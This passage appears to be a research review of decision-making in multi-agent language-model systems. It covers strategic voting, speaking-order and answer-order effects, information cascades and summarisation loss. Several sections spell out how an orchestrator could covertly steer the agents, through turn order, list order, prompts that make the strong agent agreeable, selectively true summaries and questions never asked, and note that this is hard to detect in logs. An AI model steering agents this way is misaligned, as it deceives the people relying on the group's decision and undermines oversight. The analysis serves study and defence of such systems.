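Researchers have only begun to test whether language models vote strategically. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a benchmark with 600 small elections. In each election, a model gets an assigned ranking of three to five options, the ballots of four other voters, and the voting and tie-breaking rules. A program tries every ballot the model could cast. A ballot is profitable if the resulting winner is higher in the model's assigned ranking than the option that would win if the model voted honestly.

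Half of the elections offer a profitable ballot and half don't, so the benchmark can measure both how often a model finds one and how often it votes dishonestly for no benefit. The prompts ask for an honest vote, ask for the best possible winner, stress the value of honesty or cast the model as an expert. The paper publishes only baselines, however, and no results from language models:

| Way of voting | Finds a profitable ballot when one exists | Votes dishonestly when none exists |
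|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Perfect strategist | 100% | 0% |

The random figure is 12.8% under the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, and 29.9% under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in rounds. A model would have to beat these rates to show any strategy. The rates don't show which rules language models can exploit most easily. All five rules in the benchmark collect a single ballot from each voter, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can plan across a sequence of votes.

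Some evidence suggests that models change their votes when they learn how others voted. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) ran elections with 100 simulated voters and seven parties, using four fairly small open models. The voters saw the totals from a first round and then voted again. In single-winner elections, the prompt also discussed wasted votes and named the likely winner. The effective number of candidates, which is 4 if four candidates share the vote equally, fell from 4.61 to 1.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.22 to 2.27 for Qwen3-14B.

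Strategic voters would abandon candidates with no chance, but the votes also became more concentrated under proportional representation, where small parties can win seats and voters have less reason to leave them. Llama's figure fell from 4.84 to 2.44 under that system, although the prompt named no likely winners. The models may just have been following the crowd. An agent that follows the crowd is neither sincere nor farsighted, and an orchestrator could influence it by choosing which earlier results to reveal.

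Tests of reasoning in games offer indirect evidence about foresight. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that the strongest of four models could generally work out the next state of a game from its rules, but less accurately when more rules interacted. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed when it had to follow more levels of its opponents' reasoning. The agenda with three options requires reasoning back only one step from the final vote, which is probably easy for a current model if someone asks it to. A long agenda would be harder to reason through.

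Unless prompted to vote strategically, current agents in ordinary debate systems probably vote sincerely, because developers usually tell them to choose the best answer and seldom give them the other agents' full rankings or a schedule of later votes. This is an inference from how the systems work, not a measured result. An orchestrator may not need to assume sincere voting, however. If it can run copies of the agents with the same instructions, it can try several agendas in private and use the one that works, which no human chair can do.

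No published experiment appears to have changed only the order of votes while keeping a committee of language models and its options the same. PoliticalSim includes nine-member committees, but it doesn't vary a voting sequence, and the chair chooses how far to cut or expand a bill after hearing the members. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give nine agents the rankings in the cyclic example, run all three orders many times, and check whether the decisions match the sincere or the farsighted column. They could then repeat the test with the agenda revealed one vote at a time.

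## Choosing who speaks first and last

The nine agents usually discuss the question before they vote, and in many systems they speak one after another. An orchestrator that sets the turn order can change the answer to even a single yes/no question, without needing a majority cycle or a bad default.

Suppose nine agents have to decide whether to patch the server. Each has read a different set of logs, and each set points to the right answer two times out of three. Four sets support the patch and five support leaving the server unpatched, so in a secret ballot the agents reject the patch 5–4.

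If they announce their votes in turn instead, the orchestrator can call on two supporters first:

1. The first supporter votes yes. For everyone listening, the chance that the patch is right rises from 50% to 67%.
2. The second supporter votes yes, and the chance rises to 80%.
3. The third agent's logs count against the patch. It has heard two pieces of evidence in favour and holds one against, all equally good, so it puts the chance at 67% and votes yes.
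4. The fourth agent can tell that the third would have voted yes whatever its logs showed, so it learns nothing from that vote. It faces the same balance of evidence as the third and also votes yes, as does every later agent.

The patch passes 9–0. Each agent judged correctly from what it had heard, but the vote reflects only two agents' logs. Based on all nine agents' logs, the chance that the patch is right would be 33%. Economists call this pattern an information cascade. Banerjee published a well-known model of it in 1992, and Bikhchandani and colleagues separately published another that year.

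Since two supporters are enough, the same order would turn a 7–2 rejection into unanimous approval. With four supporters, the patch would pass 28% of the time if the speaking order were random, but an orchestrator that knows who the supporters are can make it pass every time.

The example assumes that the agents' evidence is independent and equally reliable, that they all know this, and that nobody favours either answer beforehand. Each agent speaks once, votes for the answer it then thinks is more likely to be right, and follows its own logs if the evidence balances exactly. (If it copied the previous speaker in that case, one supporter would be enough.) Each agent hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, and assumes that the speaking order has nothing to do with anyone's view. An agent that knew the orchestrator had picked two supporters to go first would learn from their votes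 only that the group contains two supporters.

Some of these assumptions don't hold in debates among language models. Agents normally explain their answers, so the third agent could check the log entries that the first two cite, not just count their votes. Agents also usually speak more than once. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how prone such systems are to cascades that never correct themselves.

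The format of the discussion seems to matter too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which a model read a tally of how many other agents had chosen each option. When the model instead had to work out the others' opinions from a round-table discussion, it followed the majority much less, and in some set-ups not at all. The paper attributes this to strong models recognising the tally as a classic conformity experiment and responding accordingly.

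### Agents of unequal reliability

An agent with much better evidence than the others can break a cascade. In the example, an agent whose logs were right more than 80% of the time could still vote against the patch after hearing two supporters.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, studied how to order speakers when everyone knows some experts are better than others. Each expert speaks once, and a decision-maker then acts on what they said. The experts want to look well informed once the right answer becomes known, and don't care about the decision itself. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong existing opinion will therefore assume the evidence is probably wrong and go along with the opinion.

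In this model, an expert who is right with probability *r* reveals its evidence only if the current estimate lies between 1 − *r* and *r*. Outside that range, it would say the same thing whatever its evidence, so listeners learn nothing from it. An agent that doesn't care about its reputation follows the same rule if it states the answer it now thinks most likely. A language model told to give the best answer could therefore behave this way too.

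According to an old rule, the least expert member should speak first, so that juniors give their opinions before they hear their seniors'. The Talmud prescribes this for capital cases in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the rule can fail with four experts. Their example works for four agents deciding on the patch:

| Agent | Chance that its evidence is right | Its evidence |
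|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | For the patch |
| B | 64.3% | For the patch |
| C | 73.5% | For the patch |
| D | 83.3% | Against the patch |

Taken together, the four pieces of evidence make it 62.5% likely that the patch is right. The decision-maker's estimate after each speaker depends on the order:

| Turn | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, B, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A speaks in favour, 62.5% | A speaks in favour, 62.5% |
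| 2 | B speaks in favour, 75% | B speaks in favour, 75% |
| 3 | C reveals nothing, 75% | D speaks against, 37.5% |
| 4 | D speaks against, 37.5% | C speaks in favour, 62.5% |
| Decision | No patch | Patch |

When the agents speak in order of increasing expertise, C would speak in favour even if its evidence pointed the other way, because that evidence could not outweigh A's and B's. The group therefore learns nothing about C's evidence from what C says. If D speaks before C, it brings the estimate back into the range where C's evidence can affect what C says.

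The decision-maker in this model weighs each statement by the speaker's reliability, as a judge in a debate system might. A simple count would be 3–1 for the patch in both orders, but it can also depend on who speaks first. If D speaks first, the estimate drops to 16.7%, the other three go along with D, and the group rejects the patch 4–0.

With five or more experts of similar ability, there may be no speaking order that always leads to the best decision, because once the first two agree, everyone else follows them. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a committee that makes worse decisions after one of its members becomes better informed, even if the organiser then chooses the best order.

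In their basic model, the group avoids these problems if nobody favours either side at the start and all the experts report at the same time. If opinion is lopsided at the start, it can be better for the experts to speak in turn, because a strong expert who contradicts the prevailing opinion can bring the estimate back to a level where a weaker expert will reveal their evidence.

Experts who care only about making the right decision would always be willing to report their evidence truthfully. This suggests that an orchestrator will probably get more of the evidence by asking each agent what it found in its own logs than by asking each one for the best answer.

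### Strong and weak agents taking turns

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested speaking order in debates among language models. Each debate had three agents, two running on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. They spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and each agent read everything the others had said so far. Only the first speaker in the first round answered without seeing another agent's answer. A majority vote on the fourth-round answers decided the result.

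The researchers paired each of five weaker models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the ten pairings answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, algebra and many other academic subjects. The strong agent spoke first in one set of debates and last in the other, with the same models, questions and rules in both.

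To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model the same questions on its own. They kept the questions on which the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the debate ended with one of those two answers. These were about 45% of the total. An agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the debate ended with its side's answer.

| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
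|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 58.83% | 79.84% |
| Weak agents' influence | 41.17% | 20.16% |
| Correct answers | 66.43% | 68.78% |

The weak agents won about twice as often when they spoke first. Yet the share of correct answers changed by only 2.34 points, and both orders did better than the strong model alone, which got 62.32% right. (The weak models averaged 41.29%.)

Accuracy changed much less than influence because the stronger model wasn't always right. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means that the group chose the strong agent's answer over the weak agents' on roughly 9 more questions in every 100. On some of these questions both answers were wrong, and on others the weak agents were right. The 9 probably understates how often changing only the order changes the group's decision, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. A company that checked only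 accuracy could easily miss the effect of order. An orchestrator that wants the group to choose a weak agent's answer can make that more likely by letting the weak agents speak first.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of going first. When the strong agent speaks last, it also follows two agents that run on the same model and probably often agree, like the two supporters who start a cascade. The strong agent never spoke in the middle in any of the debates. Even when it spoke last, it won most of the disagreements, so these groups were far from a complete cascade.

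The advantage of putting the strong agent first shrank by about 0.39 points for each extra point of difference between the two agents' accuracy when they answered alone. At that rate, the advantage would be about 17 points when the gap is 10 points wider than average, and about 25 points when it is 10 points narrower. If the trend continued down to agents of equal ability, which the study didn't include, the advantage would be about 29 points. That case matters because many systems run all their agents on one model. The effect of speaking order on accuracy didn't clearly depend on the gap.

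Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and changed how agreeable the agents were. A prompt told some of them to be more or less willing to accommodate others' views:

| Instruction | Strong agent's influence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
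| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it lost by speaking last. The combination in the bottom row gave it even more influence but led to fewer correct answers, perhaps because the weak agents stopped defending good points. Prompts that made agents more or less extraverted mostly changed how much they wrote and had no consistent effect on who won.

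An honest designer could use these prompts to protect the best agent's view, but an orchestrator that writes the agents' instructions could use them to weaken that agent's influence. If it lets the strong agent speak last and tells it to be agreeable, the strong agent wins 48% of disagreements instead of 80%, and the group gets fewer answers right than the strong agent would alone. A request to be considerate of colleagues would be unlikely to look suspicious in a log.

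Other experiments have also found an advantage for going first. In simulated two-agent debates, *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found that the agent that spoke first won significantly more often than chance, whichever side it argued. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that negotiate over shared resources. In the first round, before either agent had seen any results, pairs exactly followed an explicit proposal 20.4% of the time. Compliance varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepting 44% of proposals and GPT-5 Mini 21%. An opening offer differs somewhat from an opening argument, because accepting a tolerable offer saves both sides effort.

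### Answers listed last

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the order in which agents read one another's answers matters when they all speak at once. In the main experiment, ten agents running on the same model each answered a question independently. Each agent then read a list of all the others' answers and revised its own. The researchers varied only where the correct answers appeared in the list.

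Under the arrangement that they call "Truth Last", the agents with correct answers come at the end. The table compares it with the usual fixed order:

| Model | Task | Correct, fixed order | Correct, "Truth Last" | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical deduction | 41.2% | 64.0% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logical deduction | 70.4% | 81.8% | 11.4 |
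| qwen-plus | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 69.6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Logical deduction | 87.2% | 90.4% | 3.2 |

According to the paper, GPT-4o-mini gained 4.0 points on geometric shapes and nothing on a set of mathematics problems. The paper's figures and text show "Truth Last" ahead of the reverse arrangement, "Truth First". One sentence instead names "Truth First" as the best strategy, which must be a slip.

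The larger gains are mostly in small models. Stronger models have less room to improve, but that isn't the only reason, since qwen-plus and the DeepSeek model both started at 65.2% on geometric shapes. The order can help only if at least one of the ten agents has found the right answer, and qwen-plus may have produced ten similar wrong answers more often than the DeepSeek model.

Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which ones they are, so the researchers treat "Truth Last" as an ideal. An orchestrator that wants to steer the group needs to know only which answers it prefers, and could put those last. Zhang and colleagues found that late answers had more influence whether or not they were right.

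They showed this by collecting 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of three questions. They listed all 40 answers of one kind first, then added answers of the other kind at the end, a few at a time. About 20 late answers were enough to change the outcome half the time, whether the late answers were correct or incorrect. A smaller model behaved similarly. However, they tested only three hand-picked questions, and few real debates have 60 agents.

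An honest orchestrator may also have a reason to rearrange the list. Zhang and colleagues propose putting the most popular answers last, reasoning that an answer several agents reach independently is more likely to be right. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points. If systems adopt such methods, a log in which the order changes between rounds won't by itself be evidence of steering.

The two studies of order vary different things, so their results don't conflict, even though one favours the agent that speaks first and the other favours the answer at the end of the list. Xu and colleagues changed the turn order, so the first speaker's answer affected what the others wrote. Zhang and colleagues reordered answers that already existed, which changed their positions in the text the model read before it replied, but not their content.

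An orchestrator would therefore call on its preferred agent first when agents take turns, but list that agent's answer last when they speak simultaneously. The last speaker in a turn-taking debate could also have an advantage, since its message is the most recent text, but in the debates that Xu and colleagues ran, the advantage of speaking early was evidently stronger.

### When the first speaker's influence fades

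The effect of speaking order may not last until the vote. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), three agents debated American politics as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party. Each gave an opening statement, took part in ten rounds of discussion and made a closing statement. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated every message from 1 to 7 for how strongly its speaker would agree with a statement on the topic.

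The researchers tried all six speaking orders. The order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In their opening statements and the early rounds, all the agents leaned further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whoever had started.

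The closing statement may have removed some of the effect. In a separate comparison, Republican agents changed their attitudes far more in their last message when the researchers announced it as a closing statement than when they presented it as another round, moving towards the Democrats on most topics. Announcing that the debate is ending can therefore change what agents say, regardless of who spoke first.

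In Xu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, speaking order still had a large effect after four rounds. The difference may arise because Bandaru and colleagues assigned political roles, which gave each agent a fixed position to return to. They also let the debate run longer. Their agents never made a group decision, so the experiment can't show whether a vote would have changed. If an early speaker's influence fades over ten rounds, an orchestrator that also decides when to vote could hold the vote before that happens.

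### Agents that keep their answers

An orchestrator can gain little from the speaking order if the agents don't change their minds. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how often they do. Two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6, all newer than the models in the studies of speaking order. Each agent answered before reading the others' answers.

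The agents then replied to one another, under instructions to make each turn friendly, neutral or hostile. At the end, they still held their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. In two-agent debates, they switched options in about 5% of turns.

The tone of the discussion was a poor guide to these switches. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% when given hostile ones, but their answers barely changed in either case. Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose whatever they had just read. The agents that received these objections switched options 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

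Most switches followed an explicit concession. When one agent objected and the other said it strongly agreed with the objection, the second agent changed its option in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the mix of models. Each percentage comes from at most 20 turns. In one example, the agent conceded because its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered.

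Qian suspects that such moments are rare because the agents all work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools. The agents in the server case have different information, so a database agent that finds a corrupted table might persuade the others much more easily than these agents persuaded one another. Opinion questions also have no correct answer, so no agent could show that another had made an error.

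Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, saw similar persistence in simulated foreign policy committees. They gave GPT-4o agents the profiles of real survey respondents and repeated an experiment originally run with human groups. In each round, all the agents read the same chat history and wrote at the same time, and at the end each gave its decision privately. The researchers read selected transcripts and report that agents rarely reversed a position once they had stated it.

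In one group, four of the five agents preferred a policy that was certain to save 200 lives. The fifth preferred a policy with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Over several rounds, the four grew more impatient to settle the matter while the fifth kept arguing for the gamble. The fifth then accepted the group's choice because it had no plan for reducing the risk, but it still regretted the lost opportunity.

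These agents held to their opinions partly because their instructions told them to stay in character and be consistent with their earlier messages. The researchers also chose which transcripts to describe, and they don't report how often agents changed their minds across all the groups. They noticed that when opinions stay fixed, majority, median and unanimity rules can produce different decisions from the same final answers. An orchestrator that can't persuade such agents by changing the speaking order may still be able to influence the decision through the agenda or the aggregation rule.

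### Do independent first answers protect the group?

Much of the disagreement between these experiments could come from whether agents answered before seeing the others' views. Speaking order had a clear effect in experiments where most agents heard someone else before giving any answer of their own, but agents rarely changed their minds in experiments where they had usually taken a position first.

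| Study | Did all agents answer before reading others? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No, only the first speaker | Strong agent's influence 21 points higher when it spoke first |
| Bandaru and colleagues | No, they made opening statements in turn | Order affected early rounds but not closing statements |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Listing correct answers last added up to 24.4 points |
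| Qian | Yes | Agents kept their option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |
| Zhu and colleagues | In effect, since they wrote their first messages at the same time | Agents rarely reversed a stated position |

In the cascade example, independent answers would help. If all nine agents wrote down their votes before anyone spoke and then saw the full list, each would know that the evidence was 5–4 against the patch, and they would learn nothing new if the orchestrator called on two supporters first.

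Even a private first answer may make an agent harder to persuade, because the agent later reads its own answer along with everyone else's. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B assigned the option it had chosen a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once its own answer was in the text. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to the agent having stated an answer at all. The honest agents in MADBench also answered before reading one another's responses, and they seldom gave up a correct answer.

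The "Truth Last" results show that independent answers are not enough for every model. All of those agents answered independently, yet the small models still changed many of their answers depending on how the list was arranged. Independent answers may protect a group from the effects of turn order but not from those of presentation order. Strong models may also resist both simply because they judge arguments better.

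The claim that independent first answers remove most of the power to steer through turn order is an inference from experiments that used different models, questions and rules. None of them ran the same debates with and without a round of independent answers. Such a round would be easy to add to the debates that Xu and colleagues designed. If the inference is right, the strong agent should then have nearly the same influence whether it speaks first or last.

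Even agents that seldom change their minds can reverse a close vote. Suppose nine agents start out 5–4 against the patch, and each independently has a 5% chance of switching sides. The group then approves the patch in about 19% of debates without any steering. If the orchestrator could prevent every switch away from the patch without affecting switches towards it, the figure would rise to only 23%. To raise it much further, the orchestrator would have to make agents switch to the patch more often, and the experiments with newer models suggest that this is difficult when the agents all have the same information.

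A round of independent answers also has a disadvantage if the orchestrator collects them, because the orchestrator then knows who supports the patch before it chooses who speaks next or how to list the answers. If the agents don't see one another's first answers, only the orchestrator knows this. An orchestrator that also decides how the discussion begins can learn the agents' leanings some other way and skip the independent round.

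## Choosing what each agent is told about the others

Agents that rarely reverse a stated position can still change their minds when they learn something new. In many systems, they learn about one another's evidence only through the orchestrator, which can forward each answer in full or summarize it.

Orchestrators often summarise just to reduce processing and keep the text short enough for a model to read. If nine agents each read the other eight's full answers, the system processes 72 answers per round, or 36,000 words at 500 words each. Sending all nine a single 300-word summary reduces this to 2,700 words. Without summaries, the number of answers to read grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so 300 agents would read 89,700 answers per round. Zhang describes two methods for training the step that combines agents' results. Both rely on model-written summaries, which Zhang calls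 "lossy and uncalibrated", and no method in the survey explicitly models how uncertain each agent is.

An orchestrator can steer the group without writing anything false in a summary. It can choose how many dissenters to mention, how much space to give each argument, which reasons to keep, and whether to mention doubts.

### Two true summaries of nine opinions

Suppose the agents have narrowed the choice for the payment server to patching or rolling back:

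| Agent | Prefers | Main reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Roll back | The server is charging some customers twice | None |
| Complaints | Roll back | Complaints are doubling every 20 minutes | None |
| Testing | Roll back | Nobody has tested a patch under normal load | None |
| Sales | Roll back | The old version handled every payment last week | Demand has risen since |
| Code review | Patch | One faulty line could explain the errors | There may be other faults |
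| Security | Patch | The old version has a hole that attackers know about | None |
| Releases | Patch | The last rollback took four hours | None |
| Compliance | Patch | The old version conflicts with a new rule on card data | The rule may not apply yet |
| Network | Patch | The errors affect only one type of card | The sample is small |

Two more agents, which haven't seen the logs, each receive a summary. The first one reads:

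"Most agents favour the patch. The code reviewer has found a faulty line that could explain the errors. The old version has a security hole and conflicts with a new rule on card data, and the last rollback took four hours. But nobody has tested a patch under normal load."

The second one reads:

"The agents are divided. The server is charging some customers twice, complaints are doubling every 20 minutes, nobody has tested a patch under normal load, and the old version handled every payment last week. On the other side, the code reviewer has found a faulty line but warns that there may be other faults."

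Both summaries are true, and a 5–4 split can fairly be described as "most" or "divided". But the two readers could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose, as in the cascade example, that each reason independently points to the better option two times out of three. All nine reasons together would make it 67% likely that the patch is better. The first reader has four reasons for the patch and one against, so it puts the chance at 89%. The second has one for and four against, so it puts the chance at 11%.

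A reader that knows there are nine agents might notice that four reasons are missing. If the first reader assumed that all four counted against the patch, its estimate would drop to 33%, which is also wrong. It can't read every summary this suspiciously, because honest summaries leave things out too. If the agents can't message one another directly, none of them can compare the two versions.

### How a deciding agent reacts to numbers and length

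Real models weigh reasons less neatly than this. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how one deciding agent responds to the opinions of five peers. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, while the others tried to answer correctly. The deciding agent read all five opinions and then gave the final answer.

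The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The questions came from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions; and MetaTool, which asks whether a task needs a tool and which one. In most models, accuracy held up fairly well against one or two wrong peers and fell much faster once there were three. These are the percentages of correct answers on the science, mathematics and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%:

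| Model | No wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 32.5 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 38.2 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 15.2 |

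The researchers shuffled the opinions each time, so the position of the wrong answers in the list doesn't explain the drop. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern. On BBQ questions about race where the right answer is that it can't be determined from the text, its accuracy was 98.6% with two wrong peers, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the deciding agent was following its prompt, which told it to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents". An agent told to check the evidence itself might hold out longer. But some explanations that the researchers collected separately suggest that the number of peers who agreed also mattered. In one question, a witness says a man started a fight by throwing a bottle at a bartender. Three of the five peers said nobody could tell who started it, and the deciding agent agreed, citing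 the majority.

Ko and colleagues lengthened a single wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. This mattered most on BBQ questions about gender where the text gives the answer, lowering Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%. Adding a second wrong peer with a one-sentence argument instead lowered it to 65.1%, so the longer argument reduced accuracy more than half as much as a second wrong peer did. On MMLU-Pro, the longer argument lowered the same model's accuracy by less than two points in every subject group. Ko and colleagues tested this only on the two Qwen models, and a longer argument can also contain more reasons, so the effect may not come from length alone.

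The quality of the peers' writing may also matter. Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when it faced three wrong peers that also ran on Qwen2.5 7B, and 22.6% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, presumably because larger models write more convincing arguments.

An orchestrator that writes the summaries controls most of what the researchers varied. It decides how many supporters of each answer appear, how long each argument is and how persuasive it sounds. If two of five peers are wrong, the orchestrator can make them look like a majority by passing on both of their opinions and only one of the other three. It can also rewrite a weak agent's argument in the style of a strong agent.

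However, Ko and colleagues didn't test a hostile summariser. Their deciding agent read the peers' own words, and the peers who were wrong could invent evidence. An orchestrator that keeps its summary truthful can only use arguments that honest agents have made, which may be less persuasive. The models they tested also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may resist better.

### What honest summaries leave out

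Models often omit minority views from summaries even when not told to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this with 18 models that summarised opinions from the American public. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 people each gave an opinion and said whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

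Every summarising model represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 on the study's overall quality score, and randomly chosen groups of the same relative size showed a gap of 0.001 to 0.002. The scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human judges (about 0.48), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

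The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored lower too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, although few came from people who saw themselves as a minority. Self-described minorities tended to write hesitantly, and the researchers suggest that summarisers overlook hesitant statements as well as rare arguments. In the server case, a summariser could overlook an agent's report of a strange log entry both because the entry is unusual and because the agent isn't sure what it means. The order in which the models read the opinions made no meaningful difference.

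A summary that reports only the majority's answer can leave out a correct one. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), debates among three agents ended in a 2–1 split on 39.1% of questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Such summaries would therefore have hidden a correct answer on about 10% of all questions.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in 14,400 runs of systems in which agents play medical specialists. An automated auditor found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. In 28.76%, the system gave weight to an agent's role in its final answer instead of checking the agent's evidence. The rate of this problem rose from 35.30% at the first synthesis step to 68.75% at the third. Medical experts rejected about a quarter of the auditor's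 positive findings in a sample, so these rates are approximate.

Repeated summarising also loses information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied agents that work out the rules of a task and pass them to a successor. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each summary drew on the original record. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), a chain of agents judged how true various claims were, and its verdicts bunched more closely around the middle of the scale than a single agent's did. An orchestrator that wants a cautious compromise may therefore get one just by adding intermediate steps.

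The choice of summariser also matters. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average when asked to describe news articles briefly, while Gemini 3 wrote 146. GPT-4.1 also lost more facts than Gemini 3 in several of the paper's main tests of group discussion.

These habits make steering harder to recognise. If a summary leaves out a dissenter, the orchestrator may have done so on purpose or may have summarised the way most models do. An orchestrator could also exploit the habit by summarising when it agrees with the majority and relaying full answers when it doesn't.

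### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Selective relaying can do the most damage when no single agent has enough information to find the answer. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such problems.

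In one problem, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two have facts that rule out the third place, East Town. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway. An orchestrator might be able to steer the group to West City just by leaving out the planned dam release, because the news that the river is still below the bridge would then sound reassuring.

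Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Human groups also struggle with these problems. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found people spend much more time discussing facts they share than facts only one of them knows.

Li, Naito and Shirado then tried several ways of helping the agents on 18 of the problems:

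| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary summarises the disclosed facts each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The secretary helped, especially with Gemini, but it could repeat only what agents had already said. The agents did very well once they had all the facts, so their main difficulty was getting the facts into the discussion. An orchestrator can make this harder without deleting any messages, for example by never asking the agent that knows about the dam what it has found.

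*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much dissent a group must hear to correct itself. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it repeats the majority's answer with probability *c*. If it does, it adopts that answer as its own belief with probability *a*. An agent that states its own view may reconsider when others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering corrects beliefs.

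Suppose that only a few agents start with the right answer. Their number grows if honest dissent corrects beliefs faster than conformity spoils them:

(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ/(γ + *a*)

In the paper's illustration, where γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, discussion can rescue the group only if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

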